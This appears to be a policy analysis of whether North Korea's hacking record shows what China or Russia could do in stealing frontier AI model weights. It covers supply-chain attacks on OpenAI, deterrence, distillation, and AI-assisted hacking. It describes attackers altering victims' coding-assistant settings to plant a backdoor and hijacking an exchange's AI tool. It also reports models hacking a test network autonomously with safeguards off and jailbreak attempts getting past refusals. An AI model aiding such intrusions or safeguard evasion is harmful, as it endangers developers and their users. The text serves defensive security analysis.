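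The incident doesn't show that the hackers could have got OpenAI's model weights. A job that signs Mac apps doesn't need the weights, and OpenAI found no sign that the hackers went further. It also doesn't show that OpenAI would have stopped them if they had tried. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they picked OpenAI as a target or realised they had reached it, and UNC1069 is mainly interested in money. The malware also had little time to work, since such jobs usually run on temporary machines that disappear when the job ends.

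A similar attack in May 2026 got further. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), another poisoned package infected two employees' devices. OpenAI had started introducing stricter settings after the Axios attack, but these devices didn't have them yet. The malware got into some of the internal code repositories the two employees could access and stole a limited number of passwords or similar credentials. The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, which the company had to replace again. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had used the credentials or taken other code. OpenAI doesn't say who the attackers were, so the case can't count towards North Korea's record, but it shows how a poisoned package can give attackers access to a frontier developer's internal code.

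The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a package that connects software to different AI models, appears to be the work of a group called TeamPCP, although some accounts blame North Korea. Larsen and colleagues attribute it to TeamPCP, and The Hacker News describes the group as cybercriminals who first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used.

The criminals' campaign is still relevant to how hard it is to copy large files. One victim of the Trivy compromise was Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies. The extortion group LAPSUS$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes from it. Mercor hasn't said how much it lost, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. If the claim is true, criminals took as much data as a large model's weights might occupy, though Mercor's data was probably much less well protected than a frontier developer's weights.

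### Spying on defence companies

North Korea's hackers steal technical secrets as well as money. In July 2024, American prosecutors charged a member of Andariel, a North Korean hacking group, and described some of the group's break-ins. The hackers took more than 30 gigabytes from one American defence contractor, including technical information about materials used in military aircraft and satellites. They also spent more than three months in NASA's network and took at least 17 gigabytes.

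North Korean hackers have even spied on Russia, one of their country's few partners. Reuters reported in 2023 that they had been inside the computer networks of NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile designer, for at least five months.

These cases are closer to an attack on an AI developer than a cryptocurrency theft is, because the hackers had to find useful files and copy them while staying hidden. But the information from the American contractor was unclassified, and much of it dated from 2010 or earlier. Such files are much easier to steal than a defence company's most closely guarded designs. The espionage record is therefore good evidence that North Korea could steal research an AI developer left on ordinary office systems, but weaker evidence that it could steal anything the developer had taken care to isolate.

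### Jobs at AI companies

North Korea's IT workers have already taken sensitive technology from a company that works with AI. In April 2026, a court sentenced two Americans for helping North Korean workers use at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. One was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. For about ten weeks in early 2024, someone abroad used the contractor's laptop and files without permission, and took technical data subject to US export controls. The contractor was not a frontier AI developer, and the department doesn't mention any theft of model weights.

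Many more of these workers have applied to AI companies. In *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, Conant and Tilley (2025) of Okta, which sells login security, studied more than 130 identities that had obtained over 6,500 first interviews at about 5,000 companies. They found a marked rise since mid-2023 in interviews at AI companies and at other businesses that were adding AI to their products.

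Conant and Tilley think the applicants were probably going where the jobs were, since AI companies were hiring many engineers. At most 10 per cent of the applicants in their sample got a second interview, which would be no more than about 650 second interviews across all industries, though Conant and Tilley are less sure of what happened after the first interview. Their figures are evidence of many attempts, but not of how many North Koreans were hired by AI companies, let alone by frontier developers.

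A worker who did get hired could leak research without intending to steal anything. Most of these workers have to record their screens so that their managers can check their daily work, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). At an AI developer, such a recording could include training code, test results and discussions of what had failed. An expert could learn a lot from it but couldn't use it to reconstruct a model's weights.

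The skill behind the hiring scheme carries over to AI companies, which supports the idea that North Korea's record is relevant to them. But the FBI says that North Korea is the only country to put state-level resources into getting teams of people hired by Western companies under false pretences. A defender of the lower bound therefore can't base the argument on this skill, and has to rely on China's other ways in, such as recruited insiders.

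### China's own speciality

If practice at a particular kind of theft matters, it should also count in China's favour. Its hackers and spies have concentrated for years on stealing foreign technology, from aircraft designs to source code. China therefore has regular practice at this kind of theft as well as a larger operation than North Korea's.

Google found that state spies and criminal extortionists increasingly targeted private AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. A Chinese state group that Google calls UNC6508 targeted AI research at universities, medical institutions and military research centres in North America. The criminals stole models, prompts and source code and threatened to publish them.

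Practice at stealing technology should help most in the later stages of an attack, where North Korea's experience with exchanges is least useful. The thieves have to recognise which documents matter, copy them without alerting the owner and get them to people who can use them. A Chinese group would probably be better at all of this than North Korean hackers who had spent their careers stealing cryptocurrency.

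This is a good answer to anyone who says that North Korea's specialisation should reassure AI developers about China. But it relies on China's own record, so someone could accept it and still think that we can learn almost nothing from the exchange thefts about the security of model weights.

China's record has the same gap. No public case shows Chinese hackers copying a frontier model's weights from a developer that was watching for it. Most of China's known thefts involved documents, designs, emails or source code, and the targets that Infosecurity Magazine lists for UNC6508 are research institutions, which are usually more open than a frontier developer. China's record makes it a serious threat to research, but its chance of stealing weights depends heavily on how well the developer limits and monitors large copies. Neither Chinese nor North Korean hackers are known to have tested those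 defenses at a frontier AI developer.

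## How much of North Korea's success comes from accepting the risk of being caught?

Chinese and Russian hackers may have most of the skills that North Korea's hackers have shown, but their governments won't necessarily let them use every method that works. The special-case view includes two objections based on this difference, one about capability and one about willingness. The risk-tolerance objection is that North Korea's hackers can use methods that quickly expose them, so their results may overstate what a state could achieve if it had to stay hidden. The diplomatic-cost objection is that China and Russia have more to lose when another government blames them, so they may attack less often.

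A state can want its hacking to stay secret even if it cares little about the diplomatic consequences of being caught. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, probably worries little about more sanctions, but it still wants its hackers to stay hidden because they lose their access once the victim finds them.

### Thieves can stop hiding sooner than spies

A state that insists on secrecy can use only some of the methods open to a state that doesn't. With equal skill and resources, its best method can't be better than the other state's best:

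P(success, if it must stay hidden) ≤ P(success, if it can accept exposure).

Discovery cost North Korea's hackers some of the money they stole, but they kept the rest. At Binance, they hid for five months, then stopped hiding and kept taking money for hours after staff had noticed. Radcliffe reported that they were still converting it, mainly into Ethereum, when the FBI named North Korea. After the Bybit theft, the hackers laundered at least $160 million in the first 48 hours, according to CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*.

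Spies usually want to return to the same target. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of Chinese hacking by the security firm FireEye, describes a group that broke into an American software company in December 2012. The group returned in 2014 to package data about navigation projects, and again in early 2016 to look at files from the same projects. If the company had found and removed the hackers in 2012, they might have got nothing.

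Someone stealing model weights could accept being caught afterwards or try to stay hidden. The copying has to finish before the developer notices and cuts it off, but a complete copy is useful even if the developer discovers the theft the next day. A state that wanted every new model, or feared being blamed, would need to stay hidden for longer.

A cautious state would also be willing to take most of the steps in the Binance theft. It might avoid the poisoned search advertisement, which could infect strangers who would report it. It might also not want its own officers on video calls with the target, but it could hire other people for those. Stealing the token and deploying the container didn't require accepting the risk of being caught, since the hackers were trying to do both unnoticed. North Korea's indifference to exposure therefore explains little of how it got in, though it explains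 a good deal of how it got away with the money.

North Korea's spying also shows that its hackers can hide when they need to. They stayed inside a Russian missile designer's networks for at least five months and South Korea's court system for two years. But those victims were probably easier targets than a frontier AI developer, and hiding from a better security team might be much harder.

A cautious state could also use North Korea's methods and let North Korea take the blame. In February 2018, Russia tried to frame North Korea when its hackers disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, using malware with planted clues that pointed to North Korea. Researchers spotted the forgery, and American prosecutors later charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Fake job interviews are now so closely associated with North Korea that another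 state's hackers could use them as a disguise.

Accepting exposure also lets North Korea steal more often. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reports 58 North Korean cyberattacks from 2017 to 2023, mostly on cryptocurrency companies, and 47 cryptocurrency thefts in 2024. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes 79 of the industry's 656 security incidents in 2025 to North Korea. These counts probably use different methods, so the true increase may be smaller than it appears.

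North Korea took about $2.06 billion in those 79 incidents, including $1.5 billion from Bybit. The other 78 averaged about $7 million. Few governments would risk a diplomatic row for that amount, so a state that worried about exposure would skip most of these thefts, and its hackers would get less practice.

### What each state has left to lose

The cost a government should expect from an attack depends on three things:

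expected cost = P(identified) × P(punished, if identified) × harm from the punishment.

North Korea has little to lose by being caught. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that the country is too isolated for further sanctions to do much, and has so few connected computers that its leaders wouldn't fear a cyberattack in return. Other countries also hesitate to use force because North Korea could shell Seoul or use nuclear weapons. In 2018 the FBI told American companies that North Korean hacking "will continue unabated" whether or not the US government publicly blamed the country, according to OODA Loop's *FBI to private industry* (2018).

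The money also matters far more to North Korea than it would to China. According to an article in Lawfare, North Korea had stolen more than $3 billion in cryptocurrency since 2019, and its foreign trade had not exceeded that amount in any year of that period. The article predates the Binance theft, in which the hackers took about twice as much in one night.

| Possible cost | North Korea | China | Russia |
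|---|---|---|---|
| New sanctions | Little left to sanction | Could hurt large banks and technology companies | Much weaker threat since 2022 |
| Indictments | Few hackers travel where police could arrest them | Hackers and contractors risk arrest abroad | Hackers risk arrest abroad |
| Lost trade | Small, and nearly all with China | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year with the US and its allies | Much of its trade with the West has already gone |
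| Retaliation | Few connected systems to attack | A highly connected economy | A connected economy, already in a war |

Russia has moved towards North Korea's position. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut off much of its trade. It still has oil sales to protect, particularly to China and India, but those governments are unlikely to punish it for hacking an American company. The objection that diplomatic consequences would deter other states from acting like North Korea is therefore much stronger for China than for Russia.

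American officials have responded to North Korea's recent thefts mainly by targeting the money and the people who help move it. In late October 2026, the United States sanctioned ten people and one organisation over North Korea's remote IT workers (Treasury Department, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*). Federal agents used court orders against the hackers the following month (Geller, 2026, *US cracks down on North Korean cryptocurrency-theft scheme, recovers more Binance funds*). Prosecutors then moved to forfeit more than $1.1 billion of the Binance money (Justice Department, 2026, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*).

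Some of that $1.1 billion may be money that Binance and its partners had already frozen. Even if none of it was, the thieves would still have more than $2 billion. Seizures reduce what North Korea earns from a theft, which probably matters more to it than an indictment, but they haven't yet made robbing exchanges unprofitable. *Upholding North Korea Sanctions in the Age of Decentralised Finance*, a study by the London research institute RUSI, similarly found that earlier measures against "mixing" services worked individually but had a limited overall effect on North Korea's laundering.

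After the Binance theft, the US State Department also asked all UN members to enforce existing sanctions. South Korea said it was considering its own cyber sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). Wider enforcement would depend largely on China and Russia, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

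### The 2015 agreement with China

The best-documented test of whether the threat of consequences restrains China from hacking began in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither country would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage.

China had reasons to make a deal. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, according to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, a 2018 brief for the Council on Foreign Relations. In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that Obama was ready to sanction Chinese state companies and senior officials, which would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. China sent a senior official to negotiate.

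FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and counted a compromise whenever one of them got into a victim's network remotely. It found 262 compromises from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. Segal and Laskai read FireEye's figures as showing a fall from 60 compromises in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. American pressure might have, because the indictment came at about the same time. FireEye also pointed to public exposure of Chinese hacking, Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, and his campaign against officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Because these overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed. FireEye did see a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought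 China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

One of the groups stopped attacking American organisations and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan, while another kept attacking chemical companies in the United States, Germany and Japan with the same tools as before. Thirteen groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan after the agreement. Some of the hacking also seems to have shifted to Russian targets. A Council on Foreign Relations article cites figures from the security firm Kaspersky showing that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

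By 2018 several security firms were reporting new Chinese attacks on American companies. When a reporter asked Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, whether China was violating the agreement, he said, "We think they are." But he added that the number of attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for why China's commercial spying resumed. China may always have meant to continue and "just intended to stop getting caught," using the lull to move the spying from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security. Or China may have kept to the deal while relations were good and lost interest once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment.

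If China changed hackers, the pressure mostly led it to hide better, and an AI developer now faces fewer but more capable intruders. If it reacted to the trade dispute, the threat of sanctions did restrain it, but only for two or three years. The evidence fits both explanations, and both may be partly right. Either way, the figures show some restraint, though at least part of the drop may have been better concealment.

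The promise would also give an AI developer little protection. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* notes that the agreement covers theft meant to provide a competitive advantage and leaves states free to steal intellectual property for other purposes. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) argues that this ambiguity created a grey zone. A frontier model is a commercial product with obvious military uses, so China could steal one and claim that it did so for national security.

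### Responses to SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon

The United States responded to Russia's SolarWinds operation in April 2021, four months after its discovery. It formally blamed the SVR, expelled ten diplomats, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and barred American banks from buying new Russian government debt directly from the state. The package was also a response to election interference. It didn't stop the SVR, whose hackers broke into Microsoft in November 2023.

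The security firm NCC Group calls North Korea barely sensitive to outside pressure and contrasts it with Russia, where the ransomware gangs DarkSide and REvil suddenly disappeared after highly disruptive attacks. NCC Group thinks Russia had probably yielded to American political pressure. But American and allied operations against REvil's servers may also explain that gang's disappearance. Even if Russia did yield, a government can give up a criminal gang much more easily than its own intelligence work.

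China has faced less punishment for Salt Typhoon, the group that hacked American telecoms companies. In January 2025, just before Joe Biden left office, the US Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company that it linked to the group. NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (December 2025) summarised a Financial Times report that the Trump administration had dropped plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security.

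American officials feared that sanctions over a Chinese hacking campaign would damage the trade deal reached with China in October 2025, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025). The hackers had reportedly broken into the phones of Donald Trump and his vice-president, J.D. Vance. Axios wrote that the administration had not publicly responded to the campaign, although American agencies had joined a technical warning about it in August. Early in 2026, the administration also shelved several technology restrictions before a meeting between Trump and Xi, including a ban on China Telecom's American operations, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*.

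China and the United States could both lose trade if the United States punished China. The objection about diplomatic consequences usually counts this only as a reason for China to be cautious, but it is also a reason for the United States not to punish China. In the formula above, the harm from punishment is much larger for China than for North Korea, but the chance of punishment may be lower. That chance could change with the next dispute. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that earlier administrations had also softened their approach to China during economic talks, and that indictments, visa restrictions and offensive cyber operations remained possible.

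The United States has responded more harshly to the theft of AI technology. On 19 October 2026, it sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer who copied files about its AI supercomputers. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that they included Ding's start-up and a programme that had invested in it. China promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response.

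In 2018, Segal and Laskai recommended punishing the companies that benefit from theft, because indicted hackers rarely stand trial. Ding's case is a weak deterrent, however. The sanctions came more than three years after he stopped copying files. By then, a judge had dismissed the jury's economic espionage convictions and sentenced him to 12 months in prison for stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

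### Contractors and deniability

A government can also reduce the consequences it expects to face by having someone else do the hacking. American prosecutors say two Chinese security ministries used a large network of private companies to hide their role. One was i-Soon, a Shanghai contractor whose internal documents leaked in 2024. It worked for at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, according to the Justice Department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*.

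The i-Soon leak shows how deniability can fail. Someone posted more than 570 files, including contracts, target lists and chat messages. In March 2025, prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers who they say directed some of the hacking. All ten were still at large. They were among twelve Chinese nationals whose charges were announced that day, Fortune (2025) reported. *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a study by Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, reports that China responded to the leak by classifying data about government contracts as a state secret.

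Contractors also weaken the assumption that China's leaders decide whom to attack. i-Soon sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. BfV describes one exchange in which i-Soon offered clients data about NATO's secretary general, and they weren't interested. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* describes an employee who broke into a university that wasn't on the target list, and a supervisor who dismissed the break-in as an accident. Even if China's president decides that stealing from an American AI company isn't worth the diplomatic trouble, a contractor who needs money may do it anyway.

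i-Soon itself would probably have struggled to steal model weights. It earned $55,000 for collecting data from Vietnam's economy ministry, a tiny sum next to the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation. A contractor of this kind is more likely to get into a researcher's email and find something a Chinese company would buy. SentinelOne also warns that the past targets of such contractors are a poor guide to their future ones, because they depend on which agency is paying. An AI developer that China's contractors have ignored so far can't assume they will go on ignoring it.

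### Would the costs deter a theft of model weights?

China might hold back because the American reaction could be much harsher than it was to Salt Typhoon. If American leaders saw a frontier model as a strategic weapon, they might treat its theft as more than ordinary spying. An obvious response would be to reverse Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The United States could also sabotage the data centres running the stolen model, which would risk escalation on both sides.

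The United States has reacted more mildly to past espionage. After Chinese hackers stole the US government's personnel records, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that American spies would have done the same if they could. China may expect similar tolerance if it steals a model for military use and keeps quiet about it.

Suppose a stolen model is worth $1 billion to China, punishment would cost China $20 billion, and the United States would punish it in one case out of four if it identified China as the thief. The theft would then be worthwhile if the chance of identification was below 20 per cent. If the model was worth more than $5 billion, even certain identification wouldn't deter China. The figures are invented, but a government that expects advanced AI to decide its military future could easily value a model at more than $5 billion.

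Copying leaves the original in place, so a careful thief might keep the chance of being identified low. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish, which would further reduce the expected punishment.

China also has a cheaper option, distillation, in which its companies train their own models on the answers of American ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three others have extracted billions of tokens this way since late 2024, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI strategy and think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, but they don't say that the government ordered it.

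Distillation breaks the developers' terms of use, but it carries much less diplomatic risk than breaking into a data centre, and it saves the companies that use it money and time. This alternative may explain China's apparent restraint better than fear of sanctions does.

It isn't a dependable protection, though. A company can distil a model only if it can get the model's answers, so distillation doesn't work on a model that the developer keeps to itself. The agencies also advise American companies to block suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. If those defences work, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison.

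### What the lack of known thefts tells us

Nobody has publicly confirmed that China or Russia has stolen a frontier model's weights. How much this should reassure us depends on how likely the public would be to learn of such a theft.

Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that China has already stolen a frontier model's weights, and that only one such theft in ten would have become known by now. Given that no theft has become known, the chance falls only slightly:

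0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18 per cent.

If eight in ten would have become known, the same calculation gives about 5 per cent. For a large exchange, the result would be close to zero because anyone can watch the money move.

Nobody knows the right figure for model weights, but it's probably low, because SolarWinds went unnoticed for a long time and RAND's interviewees knew of many state attacks that had never become public. A developer that found a theft might also keep it quiet to protect its reputation, or because the government asked it to.

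FireEye's count fell sharply around the time of the 2015 agreement, but CFR warned then that the hackers might simply have become stealthier. The public record of Chinese attempts against AI developers is thin, but that too might reflect stealth rather than a lack of attempts.

None of this is evidence that a theft has happened. Treating the lack of known thefts as proof that China is skilled at hiding them makes the claim unfalsifiable. The lack of known thefts also doesn't show that AI developers' defences work, because China and Russia may not have seriously tried. It would be better evidence if developers monitored every large copy of their weights, let outside investigators check the records and published the findings.

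## What AI tools change in the comparison between states

By the time of North Korea's latest thefts, almost anyone with an internet connection could use a capable AI model. If AI supplied much of the skill used in those thefts, they are weaker evidence of what North Korea's own hackers can do, and a ranking of states by human skill may soon be out of date.

### How North Korea's hackers use AI

The best-documented case is a group that the security firm Expel calls HexagonalRodent. It sent fake job offers to developers on small cryptocurrency projects and infected more than 2,000 computers, according to WIRED's *AI Tools Are Helping Mediocre North Korean Hackers Steal Millions*. The hackers used ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor to write their malware, and other AI tools to design websites for companies that didn't exist. They also left some of their systems unsecured, which let Expel read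 the instructions they had typed and a list of victims' wallets.

Those wallets held up to $12 million, collected over three months. Expel couldn't confirm that the hackers had emptied all of them, so they may have stolen less. Even $12 million is only about $6,000 per computer, and Binance lost more than 500 times as much.

Marcus Hutchins, who discovered the group, told WIRED that its members couldn't write code or set up servers without AI. He also said that the security software most companies use should have detected the malware. The group succeeded because it targeted individuals, many of whom had no such software. The case is good evidence that AI can make unskilled hackers profitable, but it doesn't show that they could rob a well-defended company.

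Expel counted as many as 31 people in the group, and Hutchins has seen North Korean operations grow as managers add recruits and give them an AI model. North Korea can easily find unskilled workers, but it has few capable hackers because most of its people have little access to computers. If Hutchins is right, AI is easing that shortage. OpenAI says its tools gave the hackers "speed and scale" but no "novel capabilities". Both can be true, because AI may let beginners write malware that professionals could already write.

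Kimsuky, one of North Korea's main spying groups, seems to be building a more permanent AI setup of its own. In August 2026, the South Korean security firm Genians said the group had set up programs for running AI models on its own machines, along with tools for searching documents and building AI agents (AsiaOne, *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says*, 2026). An AI company can't monitor or ban someone who runs a downloaded model privately (The Next Web, *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools*). But the evidence comes from one firm, and nobody has independently verified it. It also shows more clearly which tools Kimsuky has collected than what the group has achieved with them.

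In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the campaign in which UNC1069 altered the settings of victims' coding assistants to spread a backdoor. Reddy reports that the group had also used AI to deceive people at the start of these break-ins. Altering the settings didn't require a powerful model. But the hackers had to understand how programmers share code and spot a new weakness in how programmers work, which is evidence of the group's own skill.

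### Did AI make the big thefts possible?

The blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs thinks AI probably helped the hackers choose targets and design attacks in the two big thefts of April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). Security experts suspected the same after the Binance theft in October because the attacks had become more complex and precise, but nobody has confirmed it, according to Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026).

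An attack's complexity and precision are weak evidence that the hackers used AI, because skilled people can also carry out complex and precise attacks. The amount stolen is weak evidence too, since the Binance theft was so large partly because Binance held so much money. At Drift, the hackers sent people to conferences to win the victims' trust, which AI couldn't have done for them.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, reviewed the Binance theft and concluded that "none of it required a model". In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the hackers' methods were all familiar, except for turning the victim's own AI tool against it.

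Segal and the other experts may all be right, because Segal is talking about what the theft required, while the others are guessing at what the hackers used. TraderTraitor could have used AI to write more convincing messages or to study Binance's engineers faster. But North Korea was robbing companies through fake job interviews before such tools existed. Its hackers took more than $600 million from Axie Infinity this way in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

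AI is also unlikely to explain the Bybit theft of February 2025. No model completed even a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network until April 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A model might have helped the Bybit hackers write code or emails, but it almost certainly couldn't have planned and carried out the attack. Someone who discounts every 2026 theft because of AI therefore still has to explain Bybit.

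### What the best models can do alone

The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since tried three OpenAI models on a harder simulation called Zero Energy. The simulated network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more than an exchange. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the simulation and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

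GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its earlier simulations.

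Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a full account of the test conditions, which differed from a real attack in several ways:

| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | Easier than with the public version |
| The network had automated defences but no security team watching | Easier |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Easier, as if a hacker had already got a foothold |
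| The models had no internet access | Probably harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |

Zero Energy mainly tested one stage of a theft, moving from a first foothold to the right machines. The models had no employees to deceive, nobody was trying to catch them, and they didn't have to copy terabytes past a security team. The test is strong evidence that current models can find their way through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they could steal a frontier model's weights. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

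*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, is a useful check because it used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Models are improving quickly at this work, but GPT-6 Astra could not do everything that the best human hackers can.

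RAND's attacker budgets were a reasonable guide to skill when skill came from people, but the low cost of these runs is making them a worse one. RAND gives its weakest attacker, OC1, a budget of $1,000, which would pay for nearly six median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with that budget and an unrestricted copy of the model might therefore do things that RAND expected only from much higher grades.

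### Weaker attackers

If a model supplies the skill, the lower-bound argument could extend to weaker attackers, such as criminal gangs and small states that have never had good hackers. Almost any determined group could then do what North Korea does.

Criminals are already using AI for more than phishing. In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit that a criminal group had planned to use on many victims at once, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). Google thought AI had probably helped to write the exploit, partly because the code contained an invented severity score for the flaw. In September, Google described another attacker, apparently seeking money, whose AI agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026)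 reports that the agents fixed technical problems without a human operator.

According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, partly because capable open models are cheap. But the agency also says that the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools give them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. So far, weaker attackers seem to be getting faster at robbing careless victims, and HexagonalRodent fits this pattern. No public case shows an unskilled group using AI to do what TraderTraitor did to Binance.

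This could change quickly if models as good as GPT-6.2 Astra became available without restrictions. OpenAI's public version has safeguards, and only approved security users can get a more permissive one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one such request in twelve still gets through, so a patient hacker would get some help, but every attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

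### Does the gap between states narrow or widen?

AI could narrow or widen the gap between North Korea and stronger states, depending on whether a model replaces human skill or multiplies it. Suppose North Korea's people score 4 at some task and China's score 8, and both states can use the same model.

If the model can do the whole task at a score of 7, each state can choose between its people and the model:

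skill with AI = the larger of (people, model).

North Korea rises to 7 and China stays at 8, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 1. But if the model doubles whatever people could do before, then

skill with AI = 2 × people,

and the scores become 8 and 16, so the gap grows to 8. HexagonalRodent looks more like the first case, because its members could do little without AI. Expert hackers who use AI to search for flaws in many products at once may be closer to the second.

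China stays ahead in both cases, so neither is a problem for the lower-bound argument, which only needs China to match North Korea. Having access to the same models may even help the argument at its weakest point, which is whether China can match North Korea at deceiving employees online. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC expected AI to improve social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. If AI can help an unskilled North Korean run a convincing fake recruitment, it can probably do the same for a Chinese hacker who has never run one.

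The ranking could still change if the states had access to different models. American companies make the best public models and try to keep hackers from using them. North Korea can try to get past those controls or run open models, as Kimsuky seems to be preparing to do. China can use the same open models and also ask its own AI companies for unreleased ones. How far AI puts China ahead therefore depends partly on how much better the unreleased models are than the open ones. At $168 a run, North Korea could afford to attack one company, but China has far more chips, which would help it search thousands of products for zero-days.

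Stronger states are already using AI in their attacks. In September 2025, a Chinese state group used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations around the world, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group chose an American model even though China makes its own, and Anthropic detected the campaign.

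Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian spying operation that it tentatively connects to Midnight Blizzard, the SVR group that broke into Microsoft in 2023. AI let the hackers automate their work and move faster. Spies traditionally had to build new tools whenever defenders learned to recognise the old ones, and Anthropic warns that AI could make this much easier. That would help a state that wants to stay hidden more than one that accepts being caught. AI may therefore gradually reduce how much caution limits what China and Russia do.

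North Korea also now has a reason to steal a frontier model. It can't do much with most AI research, but a model that can break into company networks for a few hundred dollars would be useful to a government that funds itself partly through theft. North Korea would still need enough chips to run the model, though far fewer than to train one.

### Defenders have the same tools

A company can use AI to find its security weaknesses before hackers do, and approved defenders can get more permissive versions of the best models. A frontier AI developer can also search its own systems for flaws with its newest model before anyone outside the company has access. If the developer acts on what it finds, it could fix many of the flaws that a state's hackers would look for with an older model.

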